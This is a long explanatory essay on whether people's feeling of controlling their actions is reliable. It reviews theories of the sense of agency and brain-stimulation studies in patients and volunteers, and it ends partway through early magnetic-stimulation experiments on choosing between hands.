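# Is the Experience of Voluntary Action Reliable? Evidence from People Whose Actions Are Controlled Without Their Knowledge

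## What it means to feel in control of an action, and to be wrong about it

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. It accompanies nearly everything people do on purpose, so they seldom notice it until it fails. Nineteenth-century philosophers discussed much of it as "the will". Neurologists and psychologists took it up later, largely because they met patients who had lost it. Researchers have since used electrodes, machines, hidden partners and suggestion to produce or alter people's actions from outside, and have asked those people what it was like. Their findings bear on how far feeling that one did something is evidence that one did it.

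A pedestrian in New York presses the button at a crossing, and a little later the walk signal lights up. She pressed the button, but a timer may have changed the light. Her sense of agency is the experience, if she has one, of having made the signal change. Her judgement of agency is the answer she would give if asked, "Did you do that?" In *Sense of Agency*, the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard (2026) distinguishes the fact of who did what from the experience and the judgement, because the experience can be mistaken in either direction. A false positive is feeling that one did something one did not do, and a false negative is doing something without feeling that one did it.

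Pedestrian crossings can produce both false positives and false negatives in the sense of control. Luo (2004), in *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button*, reported that more than 2,500 of the city's 3,250 walk buttons did nothing, because officials had disconnected them once computers ran the lights. A pedestrian who presses one of these and feels that she changed the signal has a false positive. One who has given up on the buttons, but presses a working one out of habit and feels no control when the light changes, has a false negative. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, treats such "placebo buttons" as everyday proof that the sense of agency can be wrong. Luo's interviews with pedestrians make that less certain. One thought the button worked, but another had guessed that it didn't and pressed it anyway on the off chance of saving two seconds.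 Pressing a dead button is evidence of habit or hope, but it doesn't show what the person feels when the light changes.

Experience and judgement can also differ when the facts are clear. Suppose someone alone in a room presses a switch and something unexpected happens. It does not feel like her doing, yet she concludes that it must have been, since nobody else is there. In *The experience of agency*, Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013) place the experience at a lower level, where the brain registers authorship without concepts or reflection, and the judgement at a higher level, which draws on beliefs and circumstances. Most experiments collect judgements, because experimenters can record people's answers but cannot directly record their experience.

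Agency also differs from the sense of ownership, the experience that a moving body part is one's own. The two coincide in ordinary voluntary action, but Gallagher (2000), in *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, separates them with involuntary cases. A person who is shoved from behind, or whose arm is lifted by a doctor, feels that her own body is moving but not that she is moving it. Abdulkarim, Guterstam and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement*, used brain imaging to study this difference. Their 29 participants watched an artificial hand whose index finger moved while their own hidden finger moved. Earlier work had shown that people feel the hand is theirs, but not that they control it, when an experimenter moves both fingers together and the artificial hand lies in a natural position. It had also shown that they feel control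 without ownership when they move the finger themselves but the artificial hand is turned through 180 degrees. Each experience was associated with largely distinct brain activity, with some overlap in the premotor cortex, an area that helps to prepare movement. A study that asks people only whether a moving arm felt like their own therefore does not measure agency.

### How the feeling might arise

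The best-known theory, the comparator model, comes from research on how the brain controls movement. It describes the pedestrian's reach for the button as follows.

1. She has a goal, her finger on the button, and her motor system issues a command to the muscles.
2. The brain makes a copy of that command, the efference copy.
3. An internal model of the arm uses the copy to predict how the movement will look and feel.
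4. The arm moves, and the eyes, skin and joints send back feedback.
5. The brain subtracts the feedback from the prediction. If nothing is left over, she feels that she made the movement. If there is a mismatch, she does not.

The copy lets the motor system correct its errors quickly, without waiting for feedback from the limb, which, as Moore explains, arrives late. Before theories of agency used this principle, Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the brain uses its command to the eyes to predict how the image will move across the retina, and cancels that motion, which is why the world seems to stand still when the eyes move. The same cancelling would explain why people cannot tickle themselves, because a touch that the brain has predicted feels weaker. The model also fits the doctor's patient. Her brain issued no command, so it has no copy and no prediction, but feedback from the arm still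 arrives, and she feels the arm as hers without feeling that she moved it.

Haggard accepts that prediction matters but finds two difficulties. The first is that when an action goes as planned, the comparison between predicted and actual results produces no signal, and it is hard to see how the lack of a signal could produce a positive experience of having done something. People do experience the results of their actions, and often act for the sake of them. A cook who makes a soufflé still tastes it, even though the taste was predicted. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, describe the usual solution, which is to treat agency as the default unless a mismatch is detected. This saves the model but gives us less reason to trust the feeling of control. If that feeling is only the absence of a detected mismatch, people will go on feeling in control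 when something outside them causes the action, as long as no mismatch is detected.

The other difficulty is evidence that people partly reconstruct their actions afterwards. Much of this evidence rests on intentional binding, the finding that people judge a voluntary action and its effect, such as a key press and the tone that follows, to be closer together in time than they were. Many researchers use binding as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, though critics dispute that it measures agency at all. In *Awareness of action*, Moore and Haggard (2008) varied how often a simple hand action produced a tone. When the tone was likely, binding occurred even on trials without a tone, so expecting the tone must have been enough to produce it. When the tone was unlikely, binding occurred only on trials with a tone. On those trials, the tone changed when the earlier action seemed to have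 happened, which a prediction made before the action could not explain.

A rival theory explains the feeling of control by retrospective inference, in which a person works out after an event that she must have caused it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people feel they caused an action when a thought of it came just before (priority), the thought fits what happened (consistency), and no other likely cause is in view (exclusivity). He also called the feeling an illusion in every case, arguing that unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action. One can accept the three conditions without accepting that conclusion. Exclusivity is the condition that matters for unnoticed control, because a person can rule out only the causes she knows about. If she has no idea that a machine is steering her hand, she will see no likely cause other than herself.

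Synofzik and colleagues raise several objections to the view that inference fully explains the experience of agency. Inference comes too late to help the body distinguish self-made from outside sensations from moment to moment. It also seems to require concepts, yet crickets, which presumably have none, distinguish the sounds they make from other sounds. They also object that the view would make the experience of agency very prone to error. The first two objections have force. The last rests on the assumption that the experience is not very prone to error, which still has to be investigated, so it is no reason to reject the theory in advance.

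They propose, and Moore and others broadly agree, that the brain uses both kinds of evidence and weighs each by its reliability. The idea comes from research on perception, where the standard rule weights each cue in proportion to one divided by its variance, so a cue whose readings have a variance of 4 counts a quarter as much as one with a variance of 1. Signals from the motor system are usually fast and precise, so they usually get the most weight. When they are weak or missing, what the person sees, expects or believes counts for more. Nezu, Fujino and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in their review of the field, *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, in which prediction and inference both contribute, in proportions that vary with the task.

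One of these cues arises before the action begins. In experiments that Chambon and colleagues describe, people pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow, and a coloured patch then appeared. Another arrow, shown too briefly to see, came just before each visible one and pointed the same way or the opposite way. People reported more control over the colours when the unseen arrow had matched their response, although they had the same influence on the colours in both cases. They still felt more control when the experimenters changed the timing so that a matching arrow slowed them down, which suggests that they were not simply noticing a faster response. Ease of choosing therefore seems to increase the feeling of control. This is a fair guide in daily life, because people choose easily when they know what they are doing, but any outside influence that makes a choice easier will also increase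 the feeling.

*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that the feeling of control depends on a motor prediction. In each of two experiments, 16 people aimed at a target on a screen with a pen, while a cover hid their arms and the cursor was invisible. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but on some trials the colour was false. If the brain compares feedback with a prediction drawn from the motor command, a poor shot that turns the target green should feel wrong. Instead, people rated their control higher when they saw the colour they had wanted, and where the shot had landed had little or no effect. The researchers conclude that the brain compares the result with the goal and that the prediction is superfluous. They also object that defenders of the weighing theory can always say the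 motor cue had no weight in a given test, which would make the theory impossible to refute.

Schreiner and colleagues did not check whether people noticed their misses, and they concede that a liking for taking credit would produce the same pattern. The ratings are also judgements, which everyone expects to be influenced by visible results. Still, the result matters for the reliability of the feeling whichever theory is right, because people will find it much harder to notice an outside cause that gives them what they wanted than one that thwarts them.

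### Where control can enter

An outside cause can affect an action at four points, from the motive to the outcome. It can supply the motive, as when a drug makes the pedestrian thirsty and she decides to cross the road to the kiosk. It can settle a choice between options she likes equally, so that something she is unaware of leads her to cross here rather than at the next corner. It can produce or deflect the movement, as when a current through her arm muscles drives her finger onto the button. Or it can change only the feedback or the outcome, as the hidden timer does when it turns on the light she thinks she turned on herself.

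The closest published scheme is in Kong's *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026), which distinguishes agency over decisions, bodily actions and outcomes. Kong argues that deciding is itself something a person does and can feel herself do, even if she then stays still. The scheme has no separate category for motives, but there is reason to add one. If something outside a person changes what she wants, she may still choose, move and succeed exactly as she now wishes, and nothing will look wrong with her decisions, actions or outcomes.

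The comparator model similarly implies that outside control should be hardest to notice when it affects a choice, before the motor command is issued. The command, its copy, the prediction and the feedback will then all agree, so the comparison will find no mismatch. If an outside cause moves the limb directly, feedback arrives with no matching prediction, and the person has a good chance of noticing. False feedback should be between these cases in how easy it is to notice, and should go unnoticed when it is close enough to what the person expected or wanted. Control at the early points is also the least studied. By Kong's reckoning, research on agency over outcomes dominates the field, there is a moderate amount of work on bodily action, and almost none directly examines the experience of deciding.

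Findings about people's sense of control over a movement may not apply to their sense of control over its outcome. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, published in January 2026, measured how well people's confidence matched their accuracy when they judged each kind of control. On average, people did about equally well at both, but a person's score on one did not correlate with their score on the other.

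What the person gets wrong also depends on where the outside control enters. If a machine moves her finger and she feels that she moved it, the feeling is a false positive. If something steers her choice and she then presses the button herself, she is right that she pressed it, but she may wrongly think that nothing else settled which button she pressed. Some cases of unnoticed control are therefore not false positives, and a finding that people feel a steered choice was their own does not by itself show that the feeling misled them about the movement.

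### What a study must show

To count as evidence of unnoticed control, a study must show that an outside cause produced, selected or altered the action. A story about a person who took credit for an action that someone else seemed to cause is not enough, because she may have done what she was going to do anyway. The best proof comes from switching the cause on and off at random and finding that the actions change with it.

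An experiment on hidden control also needs to measure whether participants noticed the interference. A participant's failure to mention it proves little, because she may have noticed and kept quiet, or blamed the oddity on her own clumsiness. But Moore warns that direct questions invite people to give the answer they think the experimenter wants, and asking about hidden control can make participants suspect it for the first time. Researchers have sometimes excluded the most relevant trials. Schreiner and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment on action errors, by Sato and Yasuda, left out the errors that participants had failed to notice.

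The last requirement is a comparison with actions that nobody else is controlling. Suppose people rate their control over a steered movement at 60 out of 100. If they rate their free movements at 62, that would be a remarkable illusion of control, but if they rate them at 95, it would be a marked loss of the feeling. Haggard explains that this baseline is awkward to get because "Did you do that?" is a bizarre question when nobody else could have acted, and people hardly know how to interpret it.

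The experiments with unseen arrows are good studies, but they meet these demands only in part. The experimenters controlled the arrows, participants did not consciously see them, and trials with agreeing arrows were compared with trials with opposing ones. But the unseen arrows mostly made responses quicker or slower, while a visible arrow told people which key to press. The studies therefore show that an unnoticed cause can change how much control people feel, but not that anyone mistook another person's action for their own.

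### What "reliable" means

The feeling of authorship is reliable to the extent that people have it when they acted without outside control and lack it when something else controlled the action. Measuring its reliability therefore requires the rate of the feeling in each case, and a single error rate cannot replace the two. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that people feel authorship in 95% of their uncontrolled actions and 60% of their controlled ones. The feeling would then be only about 1.6 times as likely (95/60) when an action was uncontrolled as when it was controlled, which makes it weak evidence that the person acted without outside control.

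Among the actions people feel they authored, the share that are in fact controlled also depends on how often control occurs. If it occurs once in 1,000 actions, then 1,000 of every million actions are controlled, and people feel they authored 600 of those. They also feel they authored 949,050 of the 999,000 uncontrolled actions. So of the 949,650 actions they feel they authored, 600, or about 0.06%, are controlled. If half of all actions are controlled, then out of every 200 actions, people feel they authored 60 of the 100 controlled ones and 95 of the 100 uncontrolled ones. In that case, 60 of the 155 actions they feel they authored, or about 39%, are controlled.

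The feeling is equally good evidence in both cases. In the first, a person who trusts it will almost never be wrong, but that is almost entirely because control by someone else is rare. The chance that her action was being controlled was 0.1% before she took the feeling into account, and the feeling only lowered it to 0.06%. So people's everyday confidence in their own agency may be well placed even if the feeling is a poor detector of control.

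With the same invented figures, the absence of the feeling that an action is one's own is stronger evidence than its presence. People lack the feeling in 40% of controlled actions and 5% of their own, so its absence is eight times as likely when an action is controlled. If half of all actions are controlled, an action that does not feel like one's own is controlled 89% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is controlled, the figure is under 1%. An experiment in which the experimenter interferes on half the trials is therefore a good way to learn how often the feeling is missing with and without a given kind of control, but a poor guide to how often people are mistaken outside the laboratory.

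## Electrical stimulation of the brain in awake patients

Surgeons who remove a brain tumour, or tissue that sets off epileptic seizures, often keep the patient awake for part of the operation. The brain has no pain receptors, so a local anaesthetic is enough. The surgeon applies a weak current to the exposed surface with an electrode for a few seconds and watches what happens, to find out which tissue the patient needs for moving, feeling and speaking. Some patients with epilepsy also have electrodes implanted for days or longer, and doctors can stimulate the brain through them in an ordinary hospital room. In both settings, the doctor can ask the patient what the stimulation was like.

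Because the doctor controls the current, there is little doubt about what causes the movement. If a hand closes whenever the current starts and opens when it stops, the current closed it. But the patients know someone is stimulating their brains, so they are aware of a likely cause other than themselves, and Wegner's condition of exclusivity fails from the start. A patient who says "I didn't do that" may be reasoning about the electrode instead of describing an experience. It is harder to explain away the report of a patient who knows about the electrode and still takes a stimulated movement for her own.

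### Movements that felt imposed

Between 1928 and 1947 the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleagues stimulated the brains of more than 400 people. W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* describes how Penfield searched for the spot that would bring on the patient's aura, the sensation that comes before a seizure, so that he could remove the diseased tissue there. During these searches he also stimulated a good deal of normal cortex, including the primary motor cortex, a strip on each side of the brain that sends commands to the muscles on the opposite side of the body.

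Electrical stimulation of the motor cortex made patients' limbs move, and patients described the movements as things that had happened to them. One patient, whom Penfield had stimulated near the groove behind the motor cortex, said, "Those fingers and my thumb gave a jump." Penfield later recalled that whenever he asked patients about such a movement, they told him that he had made it and they had not. *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, which discusses research on intentional action, makes a weaker claim, that stimulating the primary motor area "may" lead patients to perceive their movements as imposed from outside.

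The comparator model explains this easily, because the current enters at the last stage before the muscles and the patient has planned nothing. The stimulation is like a doctor lifting the patient's arm, except that it acts from inside the body. Penfield went further, concluding in *The electrode, the brain and the mind* (1972) that human behaviour comes from an interaction of brain and mind, though he advised scientists to reserve judgement on the ultimate nature of either. The patients' remarks are not evidence for or against this conclusion, because a purely physical comparison would produce the same remarks.

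His recollection also doesn't include the number of patients or a comparison with movements they made freely. According to Mind Matters (2020), a site that argues that the intellect does not come from the brain, he did make that comparison, by telling patients to move an arm whenever they wished and occasionally moving it for them with the electrode. That would have been a good experiment, but a secondhand account written decades later is a poor substitute for its results.

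The physiologist José Delgado, who worked with implanted electrodes, reported a more detailed case. When he stimulated one patient's left parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, the right hand closed, beginning with the first two fingers, and stayed in a fist until the current stopped after five seconds. The patient knew that the movement was involuntary. He went on talking and mentioned only when questioned that the arm felt "weak and dizzy". Delgado then warned him that the current was coming and asked him to keep his fingers straight, but he couldn't. "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will," he said. If the current came while he was turning the pages of a magazine, the hand closed and tore them.

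This patient noticed the control, tried to resist it and failed, so his sense of agency was accurate. He volunteered nothing about how the arm felt, which also shows that a patient's silence is weak evidence.

### Urges to move

The supplementary motor area lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere, in front of the part of the motor cortex that serves the foot. Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, mapped it in 13 patients with epilepsy. They slid thin strips of electrodes between the hemispheres and, in sessions over several days, stimulated the area while the patient named objects on cards. They raised the current in steps of 0.5 or 1 milliampere until they saw a response, and discarded any response that came with an abnormal burst of electrical activity in the brain.

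Stimulation produced a response at 129 of 299 sites, usually a visible movement. At 15 sites, in four patients, the patient reported an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen. At six sites, in three patients, the patient felt a movement when none was visible. One said, "I feel my arm is moving."

The fullest record comes from a single patient, and it shows that the urge to move was not always the first stage of the movement that followed. At one site, a current of 4 milliamperes gave her a "need to do something with right hand", and at 5 milliamperes the hand turned over and the arm pushed outwards. This fits the idea that the weaker current started an intention and the stronger one carried it out. But at another site, 4 milliamperes produced an urge to move the right leg inward, and 5 milliamperes rotated the right shoulder. At some sites, more current produced no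 movement at all. A person who relied on these urges to predict what her body was about to do would sometimes have been wrong.

Fried and colleagues recorded the movements and what patients felt beforehand, but not whether they thought they had made the movements themselves. The study therefore shows that a current can produce something like the urge that precedes an action, but it does not show a false positive. The researchers also suspect that earlier investigators had missed such urges. The urges often appeared only in a narrow range of current just below the level that moved the limb, and patients may not mention a faint urge when everyone is watching for a movement. The same doubt applies to any older report that a patient felt nothing.

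### The patient who gave reasons

Delgado's most quoted patient considered the movements caused by stimulation spontaneous. The electrode was in the front part of the internal capsule, a thick band of fibres that connects the cortex with deeper structures. During stimulation, the patient turned his head and slowly moved his body to one side or the other in a well-ordered way, as if he were looking for something. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times on two days, with comparable results. Each time someone asked, "What are you doing?", the patient gave a sensible answer: "I am looking for my slippers," "I heard a noise," "I am restless," "I was looking under the bed."

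Many readers take this as a clear case of confabulation, a sincere but false explanation of one's own behaviour. On that reading, the current turned the man's body, he felt that he had turned it himself, and he made up a reason. This would be a striking false positive, because he knew he had wires in his head.

Delgado was less sure, because he thought it was hard to tell whether the current had produced a movement that the patient then justified, or a hallucination that led the patient to move and look around. If the patient heard a noise that wasn't there and turned to find its source, then turning was his own action, done for the reason he gave, and he was wrong only about the noise. Likewise, "I am restless" might be a correct report of restlessness caused by the current.

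A single electrode could have produced different hallucinations, so the four different answers don't show that the patient was improvising. Delgado found in other patients that stimulating the same point could bring up experiences with different details each time, depending partly on what the patient had been thinking about. Another of his cases makes this explanation more credible. When he stimulated a woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, she looked frightened, turned to either side and searched the room behind her. Asked what she was doing, she said that she felt a threat and that something horrible was going to happen. Her movements would have looked much like those of the man with the slippers. In her case the current seems to have produced fear, which gave her a reason to look round.

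The question "What are you doing?" was also a poor test, because it presupposes that the patient is doing something and prompts him to name a purpose. "Did you turn, or did your body turn?" would have let him answer either way. It would also have helped to ask him the same question after he had turned over in bed with the current off.

The six repetitions are fair evidence that the current caused the turning, but much weaker evidence of what the patient got wrong. A single case can show at most that such a mistake is possible, not how often people make it. Delgado noted that there were very few reports of complex movements like this one in human patients, although he had evoked them in monkeys.

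### Intention and movement come apart

Two much later studies, with more patients and better records, examined the premotor cortex, which lies just in front of the motor cortex. The first, *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009), compared the premotor cortex with the parietal cortex in seven patients during awake surgery.

Stimulating the lower part of the right parietal cortex gave patients a strong intention and desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same area on the left side of the brain made them want to move their lips and talk. In Scientific American's *The Will to Power*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch quotes one patient as saying, "It felt like I wanted to move my foot." Another wanted to roll his tongue in his mouth. Koch adds that patients made these remarks unprompted, and made none like them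 during sham stimulation, in which the surgeon applies no current. This control, which the older reports lack, counts against the idea that the patients were trying to please the surgeon.

With a stronger current, patients believed that they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Yong's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* describes a patient who at first felt a desire to lick his lips. After more current he said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" His experience of acting was a false positive, since no action had occurred, whether caused by him or by someone else.

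Stimulating the premotor cortex had the opposite effect. Patients' mouths and limbs moved, but they firmly denied having moved. One man's left wrist, fingers and elbow bent and his forearm rotated, but he said no when the surgeons asked if he had felt anything.

This was not a false negative, because the electrode had moved the man's arm. If he meant only that he hadn't moved it, he was right. His error was to miss the movement altogether, which the comparator model does not obviously predict. According to the model, a limb that moves without a command should feel as if a doctor had lifted it, and Penfield's patients seem to have felt this. This man apparently did not, although his muscles and joints must have been sending signals back to his brain.

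*Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness* (Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu, 2010) explains the findings mainly by prediction. It proposes that the outgoing command, and the prediction the brain makes from it, are enough to make a person aware that she is moving. She then uses feedback to judge whether the movement is going as planned. One example is a patient known as GL, who had lost sensation from her limbs. When asked to bend her index finger, she knew that she was moving it but could not tell whether the movement was turning out as she expected. On this account, strong parietal stimulation triggers the prediction without the movement, so patients believe they have moved when they have not.

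*The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* suggests that the stronger current probably activated connected areas as well, so the illusion may not come from the parietal cortex alone. It is also unclear how the parietal "desire" relates to the "urge" in Fried's patients. Yong describes the urges in Fried's patients as irrepressible, as if they went beyond the patient's own will, and the parietal desires as ordinary wanting. This may reflect a real difference between the two areas, but the evidence is a handful of remarks by patients, some in English and some in French. Haggard, quoted in The Psychologist, called the difference between the frontal and parietal experiences "the next question".

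### Felt movement in healthy people

All these patients had a tumour or epilepsy, and a diseased brain may reorganise itself. In *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2010) therefore stimulated the brains of healthy volunteers, using magnetic pulses from a coil held against the head. They tested whether stimulation could produce the feeling of movement when the limb could neither move nor send signals back to the brain.

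In the main arm experiment, ten people wore a tight cuff on the upper arm until the nerves below it stopped working. After about half an hour, they could no longer move their fingers. In a second experiment, an anaesthetist numbed and paralysed the legs with a spinal injection. Ten people began this experiment, but the researchers analysed only six because one withdrew, one received the wrong kind of injection and two could still move. Each train of stimulation pulses lasted half a second. With their eyes closed, participants rated how strongly they felt a movement from 0 (none) to 5 (as strong as the movement they had felt from motor cortex stimulation before the nerves were blocked).

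Participants still felt movements in the blocked limb. Stimulating either the motor cortex or the upper part of the premotor cortex led to higher movement ratings than stimulating a control site in the parietal cortex. The block weakened the feeling of movement from motor cortex stimulation but left the feeling from premotor stimulation largely unchanged. Before the block, every participant's ratings rose and fell with the number of muscle twitches. A few twitches remained during the block, but most participants' ratings no longer varied with their number. The researchers conclude that the premotor cortex sends out a copy of the movement command, and that people perceive this copy as movement.

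This result is hard to reconcile with the one from the operating theatre. Premotor stimulation made healthy people feel movements that had not happened, whereas Desmurget's patients moved without noticing. Christensen and colleagues find the patients' unawareness very surprising, since awake people easily detect even a single twitch produced by a magnetic pulse. They suggest that tumours, or possibly sedatives, had impaired the patients, although the 2009 paper does not mention sedatives. They also failed to produce felt movement by stimulating the parietal cortex, but this is less of a challenge to Desmurget's findings, because they stimulated a different part of it than was stimulated in most of Desmurget's patients, and for half a second instead of four.

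The ratings measured felt movement, not agency. Someone whose arm jerks when a doctor taps a nerve would also give a high score, even though she wouldn't think she had moved it herself. The study adds that people can feel a limb move when it is still, even if they have no tumour or epilepsy and their skull is not open.

### A hand that had stopped

The second operating-theatre study gives the best evidence in this group because its patients were trying to do something during the stimulation. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* (2020), Fornia and colleagues studied 12 patients with slow-growing tumours in the left hemisphere. Each patient held a small cylinder between thumb and index finger and kept grasping, turning and releasing it at a steady rhythm, without seeing the hand.

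Eight of them also reported as they went, saying "OK" for each turn that went well and "STOP" when they had difficulty. The other four answered the question "Did you correctly execute the motor task?" straight after each stimulation. The day before surgery, a neuropsychologist had trained all 12 to report trouble by jamming the cylinder at random moments. In the operating theatre, just before the stimulation began, the neuropsychologist jammed it again without warning, and every patient reported it correctly. This showed that, under the conditions of the test, the patients could tell whether their hand was moving normally or being blocked.

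The surgeon then stimulated either the lower part of the premotor cortex or, for comparison, the hand area of the somatosensory cortex, which receives touch and position signals from the body. At both sites the current could stop the hand completely, and the movement started again when the current ended. The patients' reports differed greatly between the two sites.

| Where the current stopped the hand | How patients reported | Trials in the analysis | Patients reported that the task was going, or had gone, well |
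|---|---|---|---|
| Premotor cortex | During the movement | 9 | 8 |
| Premotor cortex | Just afterwards | 4 | 4 |
| Somatosensory cortex | During the movement | 10 | 0 |

During stimulation of the premotor cortex, patients kept saying "OK" while their hand lay still. Someone else had stopped the action, but they felt that they were still carrying it out. The comparator model predicts this false positive if people feel agency by default and lose that feeling only when the brain detects a mismatch. The expected feedback does not arrive, but the part of the brain that should detect the mismatch is not working properly. Fornia and colleagues believe that this part is in the premotor cortex, and they compare their patients to stroke patients who insist that they are moving a paralysed arm.

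The researchers left four other premotor trials out of the main count because the current had also disturbed the patients' speech. (The paper once gives the number as six, but four fits its totals.) Including these trials would not have weakened the result, because when those patients could speak again, they too reported that the hand had been working normally.

The researchers acknowledge that the study was small and its design simple. It had no catch trials, which test whether a person is answering from habit or expectation. No patient received both kinds of stimulation, because each operation exposed only one of the two areas. The study also measured only what patients could report, and some stroke patients who deny their paralysis behave as though they partly know about it, for instance by gripping a bottle between their legs to open it with one hand.

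The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers calculated that such a lopsided result would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, but their test treats each trial as independent, and the running commentaries came from only four patients at each site. If the site made no difference, even a perfect split between the two groups of four would occur by chance one time in 70. The four patients who answered afterwards strengthen the evidence, but there was no somatosensory group to compare them with.

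Stimulating the somatosensory cortex, the comparison site, often causes tingling, which would alert the patient that something was happening. According to *Object-oriented hand dexterity and grasping abilities*, a review of such operations, the training for this task taught patients to report sensations from the stimulation as well as difficulties with the hand. Some of the ten correct "STOP" reports may therefore have been responses to tingling, which would weaken the contrast between the two areas. But this would not explain why patients stimulated in the premotor cortex said that a motionless hand was turning a cylinder.

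The patients also don't seem to have been repeating "OK" automatically. The researchers tested the same sites while patients counted and named pictures, and never saw them repeat themselves when their speech was otherwise intact. The patients who answered only afterwards had no series of "OK"s to continue.

Another group of patients provides a comparison that does not depend on the somatosensory cortex. Desmurget, Richard and colleagues (2018), in *Selective Inhibition of Volitional Hand Movements*, stimulated the parietal cortex of 16 people who were making continuous hand movements. At a few sites near the top and back of that area, the current stopped the hand at once and kept it from starting again. It did not affect speech or foot movements. The hand's muscles still worked, because the researchers could make them move by stimulating them directly. Fornia and colleagues report that these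 patients were fully aware that they could not move. People thus normally notice a sudden halt, which makes the premotor patients' failure to notice one more significant.

When their premotor cortex was stimulated, Desmurget's patients moved without intending to and did not notice, while Fornia's patients did not notice that they had failed to make a movement they intended. Fornia and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that Desmurget's patients had no intention, and so perhaps no prediction to compare with the feedback. The other is that current in the premotor cortex disables the monitoring of movement in both situations, so patients rely on what they meant to do, which was nothing for Desmurget's patients and turning the cylinder for Fornia's. The second explanation is simpler and would also partly explain what surprised Christensen. But the two teams stimulated somewhat different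 parts of the premotor cortex, and nobody has tested both situations in the same patient.

If this explanation is right, people in this condition mistake their intentions for their actions and report the intentions. Their reports would be correct whenever they do what they intend, which is nearly always, but would be no evidence of what they did when something external makes their actions differ from their intentions.

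### Wanting what the current makes one want

Stimulation through deeper electrodes, in and around the temporal lobe at the side of the brain, sometimes changed what patients felt or wanted rather than moving their bodies directly. Delgado described a 36-year-old woman with epilepsy who felt a pleasant tingling down her left side when the current came on. She giggled and joked, grew flirtatious as he repeated the stimulation, and eventually said she wanted to marry the therapist. A 30-year-old woman, stimulated in the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, told a therapist she had just met how fond of him she was, kissed his hands and said she was immensely grateful. A similar change followed when Delgado stimulated the same point on another day. Both women were reserved at other times, and stimulating other points did not have this effect.

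The experimenter chose these vivid stories, and he knew when the current was on. He took more care with an 11-year-old boy, whose conversation he recorded. Two judges who did not know when the stimulation had occurred scored the transcript in two-minute periods. Around the stimulations of one point, the boy's output rose from 17 words to 88, and his friendly remarks rose from 6 to 53. Stimulating other points made no difference. This is good evidence that the current made one child more talkative and friendly for a minute or two.

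Such patients may have known where their feelings came from. In the boy's next interview, when stimulation of a different point gave him pleasure, he exclaimed that the doctors could keep him there longer "when you give me these". He had plainly connected the feeling with the tests. Delgado doesn't report that anyone asked either woman why she felt as she did. Both women knew about the electrodes, so they could have enjoyed their affection and acted on it while suspecting that the stimulation caused it. The fact that they acted on it without mentioning an outside cause therefore doesn't show that they thought it was their own.

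A patient of another researcher, King, was a depressed woman with a flat voice and an unchanging face. A current of 5 milliamperes in her amygdala made her sound animated and look angry. She said that she felt like getting up from her chair, and begged, "Please don't let me do it!" Asked if she wanted to hit the interviewer, she said yes, she wanted to hit something. She handed him her scarf so that she would not tear it. He gave her a stack of paper, and she ripped it to shreds, saying that she didn't like feeling like this. When the current fell to 4 milliamperes, she smiled, said she knew that what she was doing was silly, and explained, "I had no control of myself."

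Yet she controlled her movements throughout. She chose to save the scarf, tore paper when that was what she had, and did not attack the interviewer. By the tests of the comparator model, these movements were normal, because she intended to tear the paper and did. But she disowned the wish to tear things. A sense of agency over a movement can therefore be accurate and still leave out what matters most to the person, in this case that she did not want to have that wish.

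Her case also qualifies the idea that outside control is hardest to notice when it works through a motive. She noticed at once, because the anger was sudden, had no object and went against everything else she wanted. A long-ill patient might feel grateful to a kind doctor anyway, so gratitude caused by stimulation would give her much less reason to be suspicious.

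## Magnetic stimulation and the free choice between two hands

The comparator model implies that outside control is hardest to notice when it determines what a person chooses. In the best-known experiments testing this, people chose whether to move their left or right index finger while a magnetic pulse reached their brains. Writers on free will often overstate the result in two ways, by saying that the pulse made people move a particular hand and that they still felt they had chosen it freely.

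Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which Christensen and colleagues used on healthy volunteers, sends a brief, strong current through a coil held against the head. The current produces a changing magnetic field, which passes through the skull and induces a weak electric current in the brain beneath. Over the motor cortex, a strong enough pulse makes muscles on the opposite side of the body twitch, and researchers on intentional binding have compared these twitches with voluntary movements. A slightly weaker pulse causes no movement, but it might still influence a choice between two movements. The coil clicks as it discharges, so the click can also serve as the signal to act. When the participant hears it, they choose an index finger and extend it.

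### Two early reports

In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation can influence the selection of motor programmes*, Ammon and Gandevia (1990) found that people favoured one hand after single magnetic pulses too weak to cause a movement. The pulses came from a large round coil centred over the front of the head, and the favoured hand depended on the direction of the current in the brain. Neither pulses at the back of the head nor a weak direct current had this effect.

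Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992), in *Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task*, used more narrowly focused pulses. They stimulated either the motor area or the prefrontal area further forward, or held the coil away from the head as a control. When they stimulated the motor area, people more often chose the hand opposite the stimulated side, but mainly when they responded in less than 200 milliseconds. The pulse made no difference to slower choices. Prefrontal pulses gave much the same results as the control.

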